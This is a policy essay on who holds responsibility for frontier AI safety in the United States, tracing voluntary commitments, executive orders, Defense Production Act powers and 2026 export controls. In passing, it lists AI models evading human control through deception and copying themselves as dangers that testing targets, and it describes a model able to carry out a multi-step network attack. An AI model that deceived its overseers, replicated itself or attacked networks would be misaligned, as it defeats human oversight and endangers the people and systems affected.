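# Who Is Responsible for AI Safety in US Policy: Developers, Government and Voluntary Commitments

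## What responsibility for AI safety means and how a president can assign it

In the United States, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test those models themselves and decide when to release them. The federal government asks the companies for early access and safety promises, but no federal statute requires anyone to test a model before release. The latest promises, in an accord that President Donald Trump and company leaders signed in September 2026, are also voluntary, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

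The companies in question are developers, meaning firms that train a model rather than the far larger number that only use one in a product. Policy has concentrated on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The worry is that such a model could help criminals break into a hospital's network, help terrorists make a pathogen, or do damage while acting on its own. Pre-release testing is meant to find dangerous abilities and behaviour before the model becomes available. Federal policy in this area has relied largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

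### Acting, answering and paying

Being "responsible" for AI safety can mean at least three things: having a duty to prevent harm, having to answer for a decision, or having to pay for the damage. In a hypothetical case, a gang uses a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer had the duty to act, since it ran the tests and chose the release date. Its chief executive may have to answer for the decision before a congressional committee, perhaps alongside an official whose agency had early access and raised no objection. The hospital pays, unless a court or an insurance contract makes someone else pay. People who agree that "developers are responsible" can therefore disagree about which of these responsibilities developers have. When Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", he gave them the duty to act but left open who would pay if the policing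 failed.

Primary responsibility here means the duty to act first and decide, by setting the safety standard, testing the model and choosing whether to release it. Three further tasks begin after release.

| Safety task | What it involves | If the developer holds it | If government holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Fixing how much danger is too much | A safety framework, the company's own published policy on dangerous abilities | A statute or an agency rule |
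| Testing | Looking for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Company staff and hired outsiders | Federal testers |
| Deciding on release | Choosing whether, when and to whom | Company executives | An agency that can refuse approval |
| Monitoring after release | Watching what users and the model do | Company staff with usage records | An agency to which companies must report |
| Responding to incidents | Repairing, restricting or withdrawing the model | The company's own decision | An official order |
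| Paying for harm | Bearing the cost of what went wrong | Damages or insurance | Public money |

Governments and companies often split these tasks. Leading developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examine their models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites them to give agencies up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. Under such an arrangement, government does part of the testing, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

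### What a president can order, buy or ask for

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Its legal force can come from the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or from power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). The leading case on the limits of presidential power here is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952 President Harry Truman's Secretary of Commerce seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, although Congress had refused to authorise seizures for that purpose (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2014). The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman. Under the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which courts still use, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the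 act goes against what Congress has decided.

A president can tell agencies to write tests, hire engineers or change what they buy. But without a statute authorizing it, an order telling a private company not to release a model would rest on a contestable reading of Article II. A later president can also easily rescind an order. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report safety test results, in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

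The statute behind Biden's reporting duty was the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for steering industry towards national defence. Three of its parts, called titles, remain in force, and each gives a president something different:

- Under Title I the president can require firms to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. He must first find that the material in question is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out. A model that its owner can copy at will is an awkward candidate for scarcity.
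- Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, to which an agency could attach safety conditions.
- Title VII includes section 705, a power to collect information from industry, and section 708, under which companies can make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gain a defence against antitrust suits. Developers that want to agree on common safety standards, or on a slower pace, have a use for that defence.

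The scope of the Act is disputed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds the public arguments against Biden's use of section 705 weak, though it concedes that earlier surveys under the section were one-time and that an open-ended duty to report was unusual. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concludes that none of the Act's powers neatly covers forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because reporting test results is a much smaller demand than handing over the model. The boldest idea in the Institute's memorandum is to use Title I to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet government safety requirements. The memorandum calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the end of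 the Cold War.

Most of the Act's powers are also temporary and were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The stopgap spending law recorded in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) funds the government until 11 December, and the Senate Appropriations Committee staff's summary shows that it extends the Act for the same period.

Export controls have proved more forceful. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public comment. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes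 this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department had lifted the restrictions by the end of the month (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The letter's legal basis was less certain than its effect. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies. The other is a regulation that the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as specific to military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries. The essay also casts doubt on whether a user who types a question and reads the answer has received an export at all. The user never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing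 as a service outside these rules. The essay describes the main alternative, a sanctions law called the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as an even weaker basis because it bars controls on "informational materials".

Even on a broad reading, export controls apply only to foreign users, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans. The rules also generally exempt software that anyone may freely download, which would seem to include models whose developers publish the weights.

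Federal purchasing is a blunter way to influence developers. In its clearest recent use, which had nothing to do with making models safer, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its contract. Officials also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, as Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare interpreted the last threat as a reference to the act's Title I, which gives the government power to compel companies, whereas Biden had used only the act's power to gather information. Anthropic refused, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). A president could also use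 purchasing to demand test results from every supplier, but this would not influence a developer that can do without federal customers.

A president's remaining option is to ask companies for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no statute or contract requires them to make. He can obtain these in weeks, without a vote, on matters where he has no power to give orders. He cannot enforce them afterwards, and Trump himself called the September accord "morally binding".

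Companies still have reasons to agree. Ball and Frazier argue that no developer wants to have skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and that companies hope a voluntary scheme will prevent a mandatory one. The second reason fits poorly with the rest of their argument. If a president probably cannot impose mandatory review, as they believe, his threat to do so has little force, and only the prospect of action by Congress puts much pressure on companies. The June letter changed these incentives. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and cooperated in reducing the risks, but the government imposed controls anyway, which led the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) to ask how voluntary the review process really was.

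### Why a general licence needs an act of Congress

Licensing means that nobody may release a product until the government approves it. For frontier models, that would require a prohibition binding on every developer, including one that sells nothing to the government and nothing abroad. It would also require an agency with the authority to refuse, a standard to judge by, penalties, a route of appeal and a budget. The president's existing tools provide only parts of such a system. Section 705 can be used to obtain information, export controls to bar foreigners and contracts to bind suppliers, but none of them makes it unlawful to offer an untested model to the American public. The Institute for Law & AI reviewed eleven groups of existing powers, deliberately including far-fetched ones, and asked whether they could be combined into a full system of tracking and licensing. Its short answer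 was "no". States can legislate for themselves, but a national licence has to come from Congress.

Funding also limits what a president can assign. Executive Order 14409 relies on money that Congress had already approved, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell how agencies would pay for some of the new work.

The June episode also illustrated a fairness argument for legislation. An executive letter can give the government the power to block a model, but safeguards against unfair use of that power require a statute. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the letter was plausible, but still concluded that Congress must supply meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch models on and off. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment"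 of a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. In the same essay, he asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### The case for developers and the case for government

People who would leave primary responsibility with developers argue first that developers know their models best. The developer trained the model, holds its weights and sees its failures first. Ball and Frazier observe that frontier companies increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. The best example is Anthropic's handling of an earlier model, Mythos. The company judged it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later confirmed this judgement when it found that Mythos could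 carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

The episode can also support the other side. The British testers confirmed the finding once they had access, so a developer's head start lasts only until it gives others access to the model. Governments also know things about hostile states and criminal groups that no company knows, which is one reason the tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified.

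A developer can adjust a filter or withdraw a model in an afternoon, while an agency that follows the normal rulemaking procedure needs months. This difference in speed is a good reason to leave the first response to an incident with the developer. It matters less for deciding who should set the standard, because standards don't have to be set that quickly.

The third consideration is cost. A single fix by the developer can spare thousands of hospitals, councils and small firms from each having to defend itself, which many lack the skills to do. Lawyers and economists call the party in this position the cheapest cost avoider, and they usually conclude that the law should put the burden there. This supports making the developer act, or making it pay when it fails to, but it doesn't justify letting the developer alone decide how much care is enough.

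The case for government responsibility is that developers' incentives to make their models safe are too weak. A developer bears only part of the harm its model may do, because victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a competitor that does not. And a developer that tests its own model has a large financial stake in the result.

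An example illustrates the first of these problems. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $50 million and cut the chance of a $20 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce society's expected losses by half a percent of $20 billion, or $100 million, twice the cost of the testing.

The developer does a different sum. If it would have to pay 10% of the harm, the testing saves it $10 million in expected costs against an outlay of $50 million, and it releases at once. A firm with $2 billion in assets is in roughly that position whatever the courts decide, because it could never pay more than a tenth of the damage. If the developer would have to pay 60%, it saves $60 million and waits. In general, testing is worthwhile for society when

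reduction in probability × size of harm > cost of testing,

and worthwhile for the developer only when

share of harm it pays × reduction in probability × size of harm > cost of testing.

With these figures, the developer's decision changes at a share of 50%. A legislature that wants the extra month of testing can raise the share through liability law, or require the testing and leave liability law unchanged.

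Competition raises the share of the harm a developer must be liable for before it chooses to test. Suppose the month's delay also shifts $30 million in profits from the developer to a rival. The delay now costs the developer $80 million, so even a firm that would pay 60% of the harm releases immediately. Society loses none of that $30 million, because the rival gains it, and a rule requiring every developer to wait the same month would remove most of this competitive penalty. Letting developers assess their own risk can do as much damage. If staff under pressure to ship estimate that testing reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points when the true figure is 0.5, they will expect it to save $40 million, and even a company liable for all the harm would skip it.

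A regulator can also err by requiring the extra month when it costs more than it saves. For a model on which the month would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is $20 million, so a uniform rule would waste $30 million on every such release. Officials can also favor some companies over others. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. In that dispute, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, while Anthropic maintained that a tester had found a narrow flaw exposing minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. A regulator needs detailed knowledge of a model to settle such a question, or to tell whether an extra month would cut the risk by 0.5 points or 0.1, and the company that holds most of that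 knowledge has a financial stake in the answer.

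## From company principles to the White House commitments, 2016 to 2023

American AI companies made their first joint promises about safety in 2016, seven years before a president asked them to. That September, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's research company DeepMind founded a non-profit called the Partnership on AI. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, DeepMind's co-founder Suleyman (2016) described it as a forum for open discussion that would also develop best practices for the field's ethical problems. The founders planned to invite academics, non-profits and ethics specialists onto the board, according to AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*.

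Members of the Partnership on AI promise in its *Tenets* to "endeavor to uphold" eight principles, most of which concern openness and listening to the public. On safety, they promise to work towards AI that is robust and reliable and "operates within secure constraints", and to oppose uses that would violate human rights. A company could claim to have kept the promise on safety just by holding a workshop, because the tenets set no level of robustness that a product must reach and assign nobody to check.

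### Principles and guidance before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) took the dangers more seriously. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, developed the 23 principles at a conference in Asilomar, California. Under these principles, AI systems should be safe throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and planning for catastrophic risks should match their expected impact. Designers and builders are also responsible for shaping the moral consequences of how people use their systems. Another principle concerns the competitive pressure on a developer that delays a release for more testing. Under it, teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

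The drafting method helps explain why the principles go no further. The Future of Life Institute surveyed attendees before the meeting, had small groups rewrite the list on site, and kept only principles that at least 90% supported. Wording with such broad support will rarely settle who verifies a system or who pays when it fails. Signatories also signed as individuals, so researchers could sign without committing their employers to anything.

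Companies then wrote principles of their own. Google published a set in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed weapons among the uses of AI that Google would not pursue, but Google deleted that list in February 2025. OpenAI went further in its April 2018 charter, promising that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI would itself judge whether a project met that description. Principles like these can influence employees, who may hold managers to them, but a company can change its principles.

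The first Trump administration made a preference for voluntary measures official policy. In November 2020 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking, sent the heads of all federal agencies memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). He told them to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". An agency that wanted to regulate first had to identify a problem and ask whether existing rules, state governments or private parties could already deal with it. It then had to weigh costs and benefits, and compare the AI system's risks with those of whatever the system would replace. If new rules failed these tests, the agency could turn to guidance, pilot programmes with waivers, or voluntary standards and frameworks. Before proposing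 a rule, it was also to consider relying on private certification.

Much of this is ordinary good practice. Suppose a diagnostic program misses 3% of tumours and the radiologists it would assist miss 5%. Banning the program for being imperfect would lead to more deaths, and the memorandum's comparison test helps agencies avoid that mistake. The test works less well for a general-purpose model that gives medical advice in one conversation and writes malware in the next, because no single older product does the same job. Vought limited the memorandum to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, so it gave agencies little help with the models that soon dominated the debate. He did warn in an appendix that an AI system might pursue its goals in ways people did not intend.

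M-21-06 placed duties on agencies but not on developers. Each agency with relevant regulatory powers had to submit a plan by 17 May 2021, by which time Joe Biden was president. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) contains little more than a statement that the department "has no information in response". One department's response does not show how the others behaved, but it suggests that agencies felt little pressure to comply after the administration changed.

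Biden's science advisers took a more protective approach, again without legal force. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a framework for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. Its safety principle, set out in the White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, calls for testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and accepts that the right outcome may be "not deploying the system". None of the earlier instruments had addressed the release decision so directly. Arnold & Porter's *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) pointed out that the document's first page disclaims any binding effect and states that the contents are not government policy. The law firm suspected that the administration chose a white paper because it expected trouble getting a bill through the next Congress.

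In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published a method for managing AI risk, which the earlier documents lacked. Congress had called for it in a 2020 statute, and NIST held three workshops and took comments on two drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying software to rank emergency patients might start by naming the person responsible for the software (govern) and listing whom a wrong ranking could hurt (map). It would then test error rates for different groups of patients (measure) and use the results to decide whether to fix, restrict or abandon the software (manage).

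The framework is voluntary, and NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance", its term for how much risk an organisation will bear to achieve its aims. Where no law or professional rule sets a limit, the organisation should define a reasonable one itself. Two developers might each estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new model will help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. Both could follow the framework faithfully, yet one that tolerates a chance of 1 in 1,000 would release the model and one that tolerates only 1 in 100,000 would hold it back.

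NIST's reason for this was that acceptable risk depends heavily on a system's purpose. In 2023, it also acknowledged that experts had not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risks, that laboratory results might not carry over to real use, and that developers might not disclose the metrics they had used. As a best practice, NIST recommended separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it, but companies did not have to follow this advice.

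### A precedent from the chemical industry

The chemical industry had already tried self-regulation for years. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Chemical makers faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws, and in the late 1980s their American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its principles and codes of practice, which covered matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

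In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They tracked plants owned by member and non-member chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

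King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. King and Lenox saw this as a risk of opportunism. A member benefits from the programme's reputation whether or not it spends money on cleaner plants, so without sanctions the cheapest option is to join and change little.

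The study has limits as a guide to AI. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, and toxic releases are only one of the harms that Responsible Care addressed. The few well-known AI developers also attract more scrutiny than a trade body's many members, so it is harder for any one of them to avoid notice.

King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect only because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions in the same units. No such register existed for AI in 2023, so outsiders would have struggled to find out if AI companies had made promises and then changed nothing.

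### From ChatGPT to the Roosevelt Room

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. Rival companies hurried to release their own general-purpose models. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that the commercial rush into such tools had brought both fascination and concern. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

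The administration responded by inviting AI company executives to a meeting on 4 May 2023, which WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023) linked to the rapid spread of AI tools. Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House (2023), they discussed openness about AI systems, how to check that the systems are safe and effective, and how to protect them from attackers. President Biden briefly joined the meeting and told the executives that companies must make sure their products are safe before release. The chief executives agreed that more safeguards were needed, but the only commitment the White House recorded was to continue the discussions.

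Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, said the private sector had an "ethical, moral, and legal" responsibility to make its products safe. She said government also had a role, and that she and Biden would support new legislation.

Eleven weeks later, the text of the commitments was ready for the companies to agree to. In the meantime, the White House had held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request, and Biden had met AI researchers in San Francisco. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the administration had also consulted 20 governments on the commitments. On 21 July 2023, Biden appeared in the Roosevelt Room with the leaders of seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

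*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the full text of the commitments, opens with a preamble by the administration. The preamble's central sentence on safety states that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before the public gets them. The preamble explains this duty as testing systems, submitting them to outside testers, assessing the risks and publishing the results, but it cites no statute as the source of the duty. The companies' own undertakings, listed separately, are narrower than the duty.

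### The eight promises

Some of the eight promises commit a company to specific work, but others set only a general direction, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

1. Companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm. The testing regime must cover all major public releases within scope and give significant attention to weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. To keep this promise a company would have to test every such release in all these areas, bring in some independent experts and publish its procedures. It could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its word.

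2. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They also undertook to join or create a forum for common safety standards. Membership of a forum is easy to verify. The sharing is not, because the promise sets no minimum for what a company must pass on, or how soon.

3. Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff. Keeping this promise means giving access only to people whose jobs require it, storing the weights securely and running a programme to detect insider threats. An auditor could check all of this from access records, but the text provides for no auditor. The promise does not stop a company from publishing weights deliberately, as Meta had done with its Llama 2 model three days before the announcement.

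4. Companies promised to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes. A company keeps this promise by running a scheme that covers its newest models, or by adding them to an existing scheme for software bugs. It has no deadline for repairing what people report.

5. Companies promised ways for people to tell whether a picture, video or recording came from AI. That requires a working watermark (a hidden mark in the content) or attached data about its origin, together with a tool for checking whether a given item came from the company's system. Written text is outside the promise. So are systems that a company introduces before its watermark is ready, and since no date applies, a slow company breaks nothing.

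6. Companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. An outsider can check this one more easily than any other, since a report either exists and covers those subjects or it does not. Companies may leave out findings on dangerous abilities where disclosure would be irresponsible, and they decide when that is so.

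7. Companies promised to "prioritize research" on the risks AI poses to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy. A demanding reader might look for a rising share of the research budget or for safety staff with real authority. Nothing in the text requires a particular sum or number of people, so a company with a modest research programme could claim success.

8. Companies promised to develop advanced AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education and training. A company could keep this promise by funding a few suitable projects. It places no restraint on a dangerous model, and much of the work would fit a developer's commercial plans anyway.

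Biden described the commitments in stronger terms than the list supports. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called them "real" and "concrete" and said companies would test their systems, assess the risks and make the results public. Under the list, companies can withhold some results. The administration's fact sheet also promised testing before release. The red-teaming commitment does not specify this timing, although the reporting commitment implies it by mentioning tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". Most importantly, none of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back or withdraw a model that fails testing.

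### Scope, duration and enforcement

Where the promises mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The products that had caused the alarm were therefore exempt from these promises. The promises that do not depend on a particular model, such as sharing information and researching social risks, applied straight away.

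The scope then depends on what "current" and "overall more powerful" mean. If "current" refers to July 2023, the commitments cover almost every leading model of the following years. If the frontier moves as models improve, the commitments bind only the company in the lead, and a company that merely matches its best rival has no duty to test or report under them. The list of named models supports the July 2023 reading. The text provides no way to measure overall power on either reading, and a specialised model that was weaker in general but unusually good at designing pathogens could fall outside the scope.

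The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The promises therefore had no expiry date, and delays in Congress would not end them. However, it is unclear from the text whether a state law on safety reports would be enough to end them if it covered only some of the same issues for some of the same companies.

The commitments include no common test that every company must run, no minimum score for models, and no requirement to report progress to the White House. The companies were to act immediately, but the commitments set no completion dates and no penalty for a company that does nothing. The Associated Press noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Anyone who wanted to know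 whether the companies were complying would have to collect the public evidence and devise a scoring system, as researchers later did.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several of them had no model near the July frontier, so the original scope would have required little of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore applied the model-specific promises to any generative model more powerful than the company's own best. A firm well behind OpenAI would now have to test and report on each new flagship, but not on smaller or cheaper models less powerful than its existing best.

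Other changes made the September version softer. Companies had to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and information sharing had to be consistent with their contracts. The new text also recognised that responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing and using AI. That was reasonable for a group that included Nvidia, best known for its chips, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. But it made it easier for a company to argue that a given task belonged to someone else. The September document also left out the preamble, which had contained the sentence about the companies' duty.

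Apple became the 16th company to sign the commitments in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) praised them as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", which sounded more permanent than officials' description a year earlier. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) noted that experts remained sceptical because the pledges lacked enforcement.

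### A first step or a substitute for rules

In 2023 the administration described the voluntary commitments as temporary. In the July preamble, it called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and Biden told the executives that managing AI's risks would require new laws and oversight. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

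Many early reactions treated the commitments as a first step toward regulation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, called the promises valuable but said they had to lead to binding regulations (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). Common Dreams (2023) reported that campaigners applauded the administration while pressing Congress and regulators for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails". DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) said that binding rules would take time, and that until they arrived the promises offered "some measure of accountability" and a possible framework for later government action.

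Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued three months after the commitments, gave this view some support. It built on the commitments and made one part of them, the disclosure of safety test results, a legal duty. Officials had a written list of promises to convert into law, and companies that had publicly agreed to test their models could hardly call testing unreasonable.

The opposing view is that the promises replaced binding rules. On this view, the companies received a presidential endorsement for work some were already doing, and politicians under pressure to act on AI could point to the commitments instead of passing a law. Later events also fit this view, since Trump rescinded Biden's order and Congress has not replaced it with a testing requirement.

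It is much harder to show that the promises caused this outcome. Congress did not drop the subject after July 2023. The day after the September signing, senators were due to meet leading developers at a closed-door forum, part of what Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) called a "flurry of legislative work". Congress had also failed to regulate technology in areas where no such promises existed. In his July speech, Biden repeated a request from a State of the Union address for strict limits on the collection of personal data and a ban on advertising aimed at children. The promises probably relieved some of the pressure for a law, but they became a substitute for one mainly because nothing lasting came after them. A Congress that could not agree on privacy might well have failed to regulate AI without the promises, and then there would have been no common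 list of promises at all.

### Who held the six safety tasks

The promises added outside help and some publicity to work that remained in the companies' hands.

| Safety task | Who held it after July 2023 | What the promises added |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each developer | A forum for shared standards, but no common limit on danger |
| Testing | Each developer | Independent experts, whom the developer could choose |
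| Deciding on release | Each developer | Nothing |
| Monitoring after release | Each developer | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| Responding to incidents | Each developer | Information sharing, with no duty to repair or withdraw a model |
| Paying for harm | Whoever bore the loss, unless a court, contract or insurer shifted it | Nothing |

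## The 2023 executive order and the duty to report, October 2023 to January 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

The order ran to almost 20,000 words. Neil Chilson, a critic of the order at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, found only two longer executive orders in American history, both manuals for courts martial. In his congressional testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he counted 136 separate tasks for agencies. Many of these concerned the government's own use of AI or encouraged regulators to use their existing powers. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines on building and red-teaming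 models, but developers could ignore them. The order also told agencies to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. Its direct demands on developers were in section 4.2.

### Which developers had to report

Section 4.2 applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, defines this as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and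 evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so one that refuses to discuss pathogens still meets the definition if it could give dangerous help once somebody removed the refusals.

A company cannot apply this definition to a model it has not yet trained, so the order used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write its own technical conditions. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

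A common rule of thumb shows what the general threshold meant in practice:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations and escapes the duty. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^26 and falls under it, though the two models might be almost equally dangerous. A company can do this sum before training starts, which is the main advantage of such a threshold. The disadvantage is that a developer with a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model and never cross it.

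Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for machines linked by fast networks in one data centre. Such a cluster would need just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity, or 29 days at a more realistic 40%. The government would thus learn of any site that could train a reportable model in about a month.

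### What they had to disclose

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were guarded. They had to report the results of red-team tests and any measures they had taken to make the model safer. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to make these disclosures for future large models.

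The order was less clear on whether a company had to run any tests. It required companies to report results from testing "based on guidance developed by NIST", and the Utah Attorney General, who led a letter of protest from 20 states, read this as making testing mandatory. Until NIST developed that guidance, however, companies had to report only the results of tests "that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Under that wording, a developer that had run no tests had no results to report.

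The order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. It set no maximum level of danger and gave the Commerce Department no power to refuse or delay a release. If a company's testers found that a new model gave a novice useful help with growing a dangerous virus, section 4.2 required the company to report the finding and describe what it had done about it. The company could then release the model the same day.

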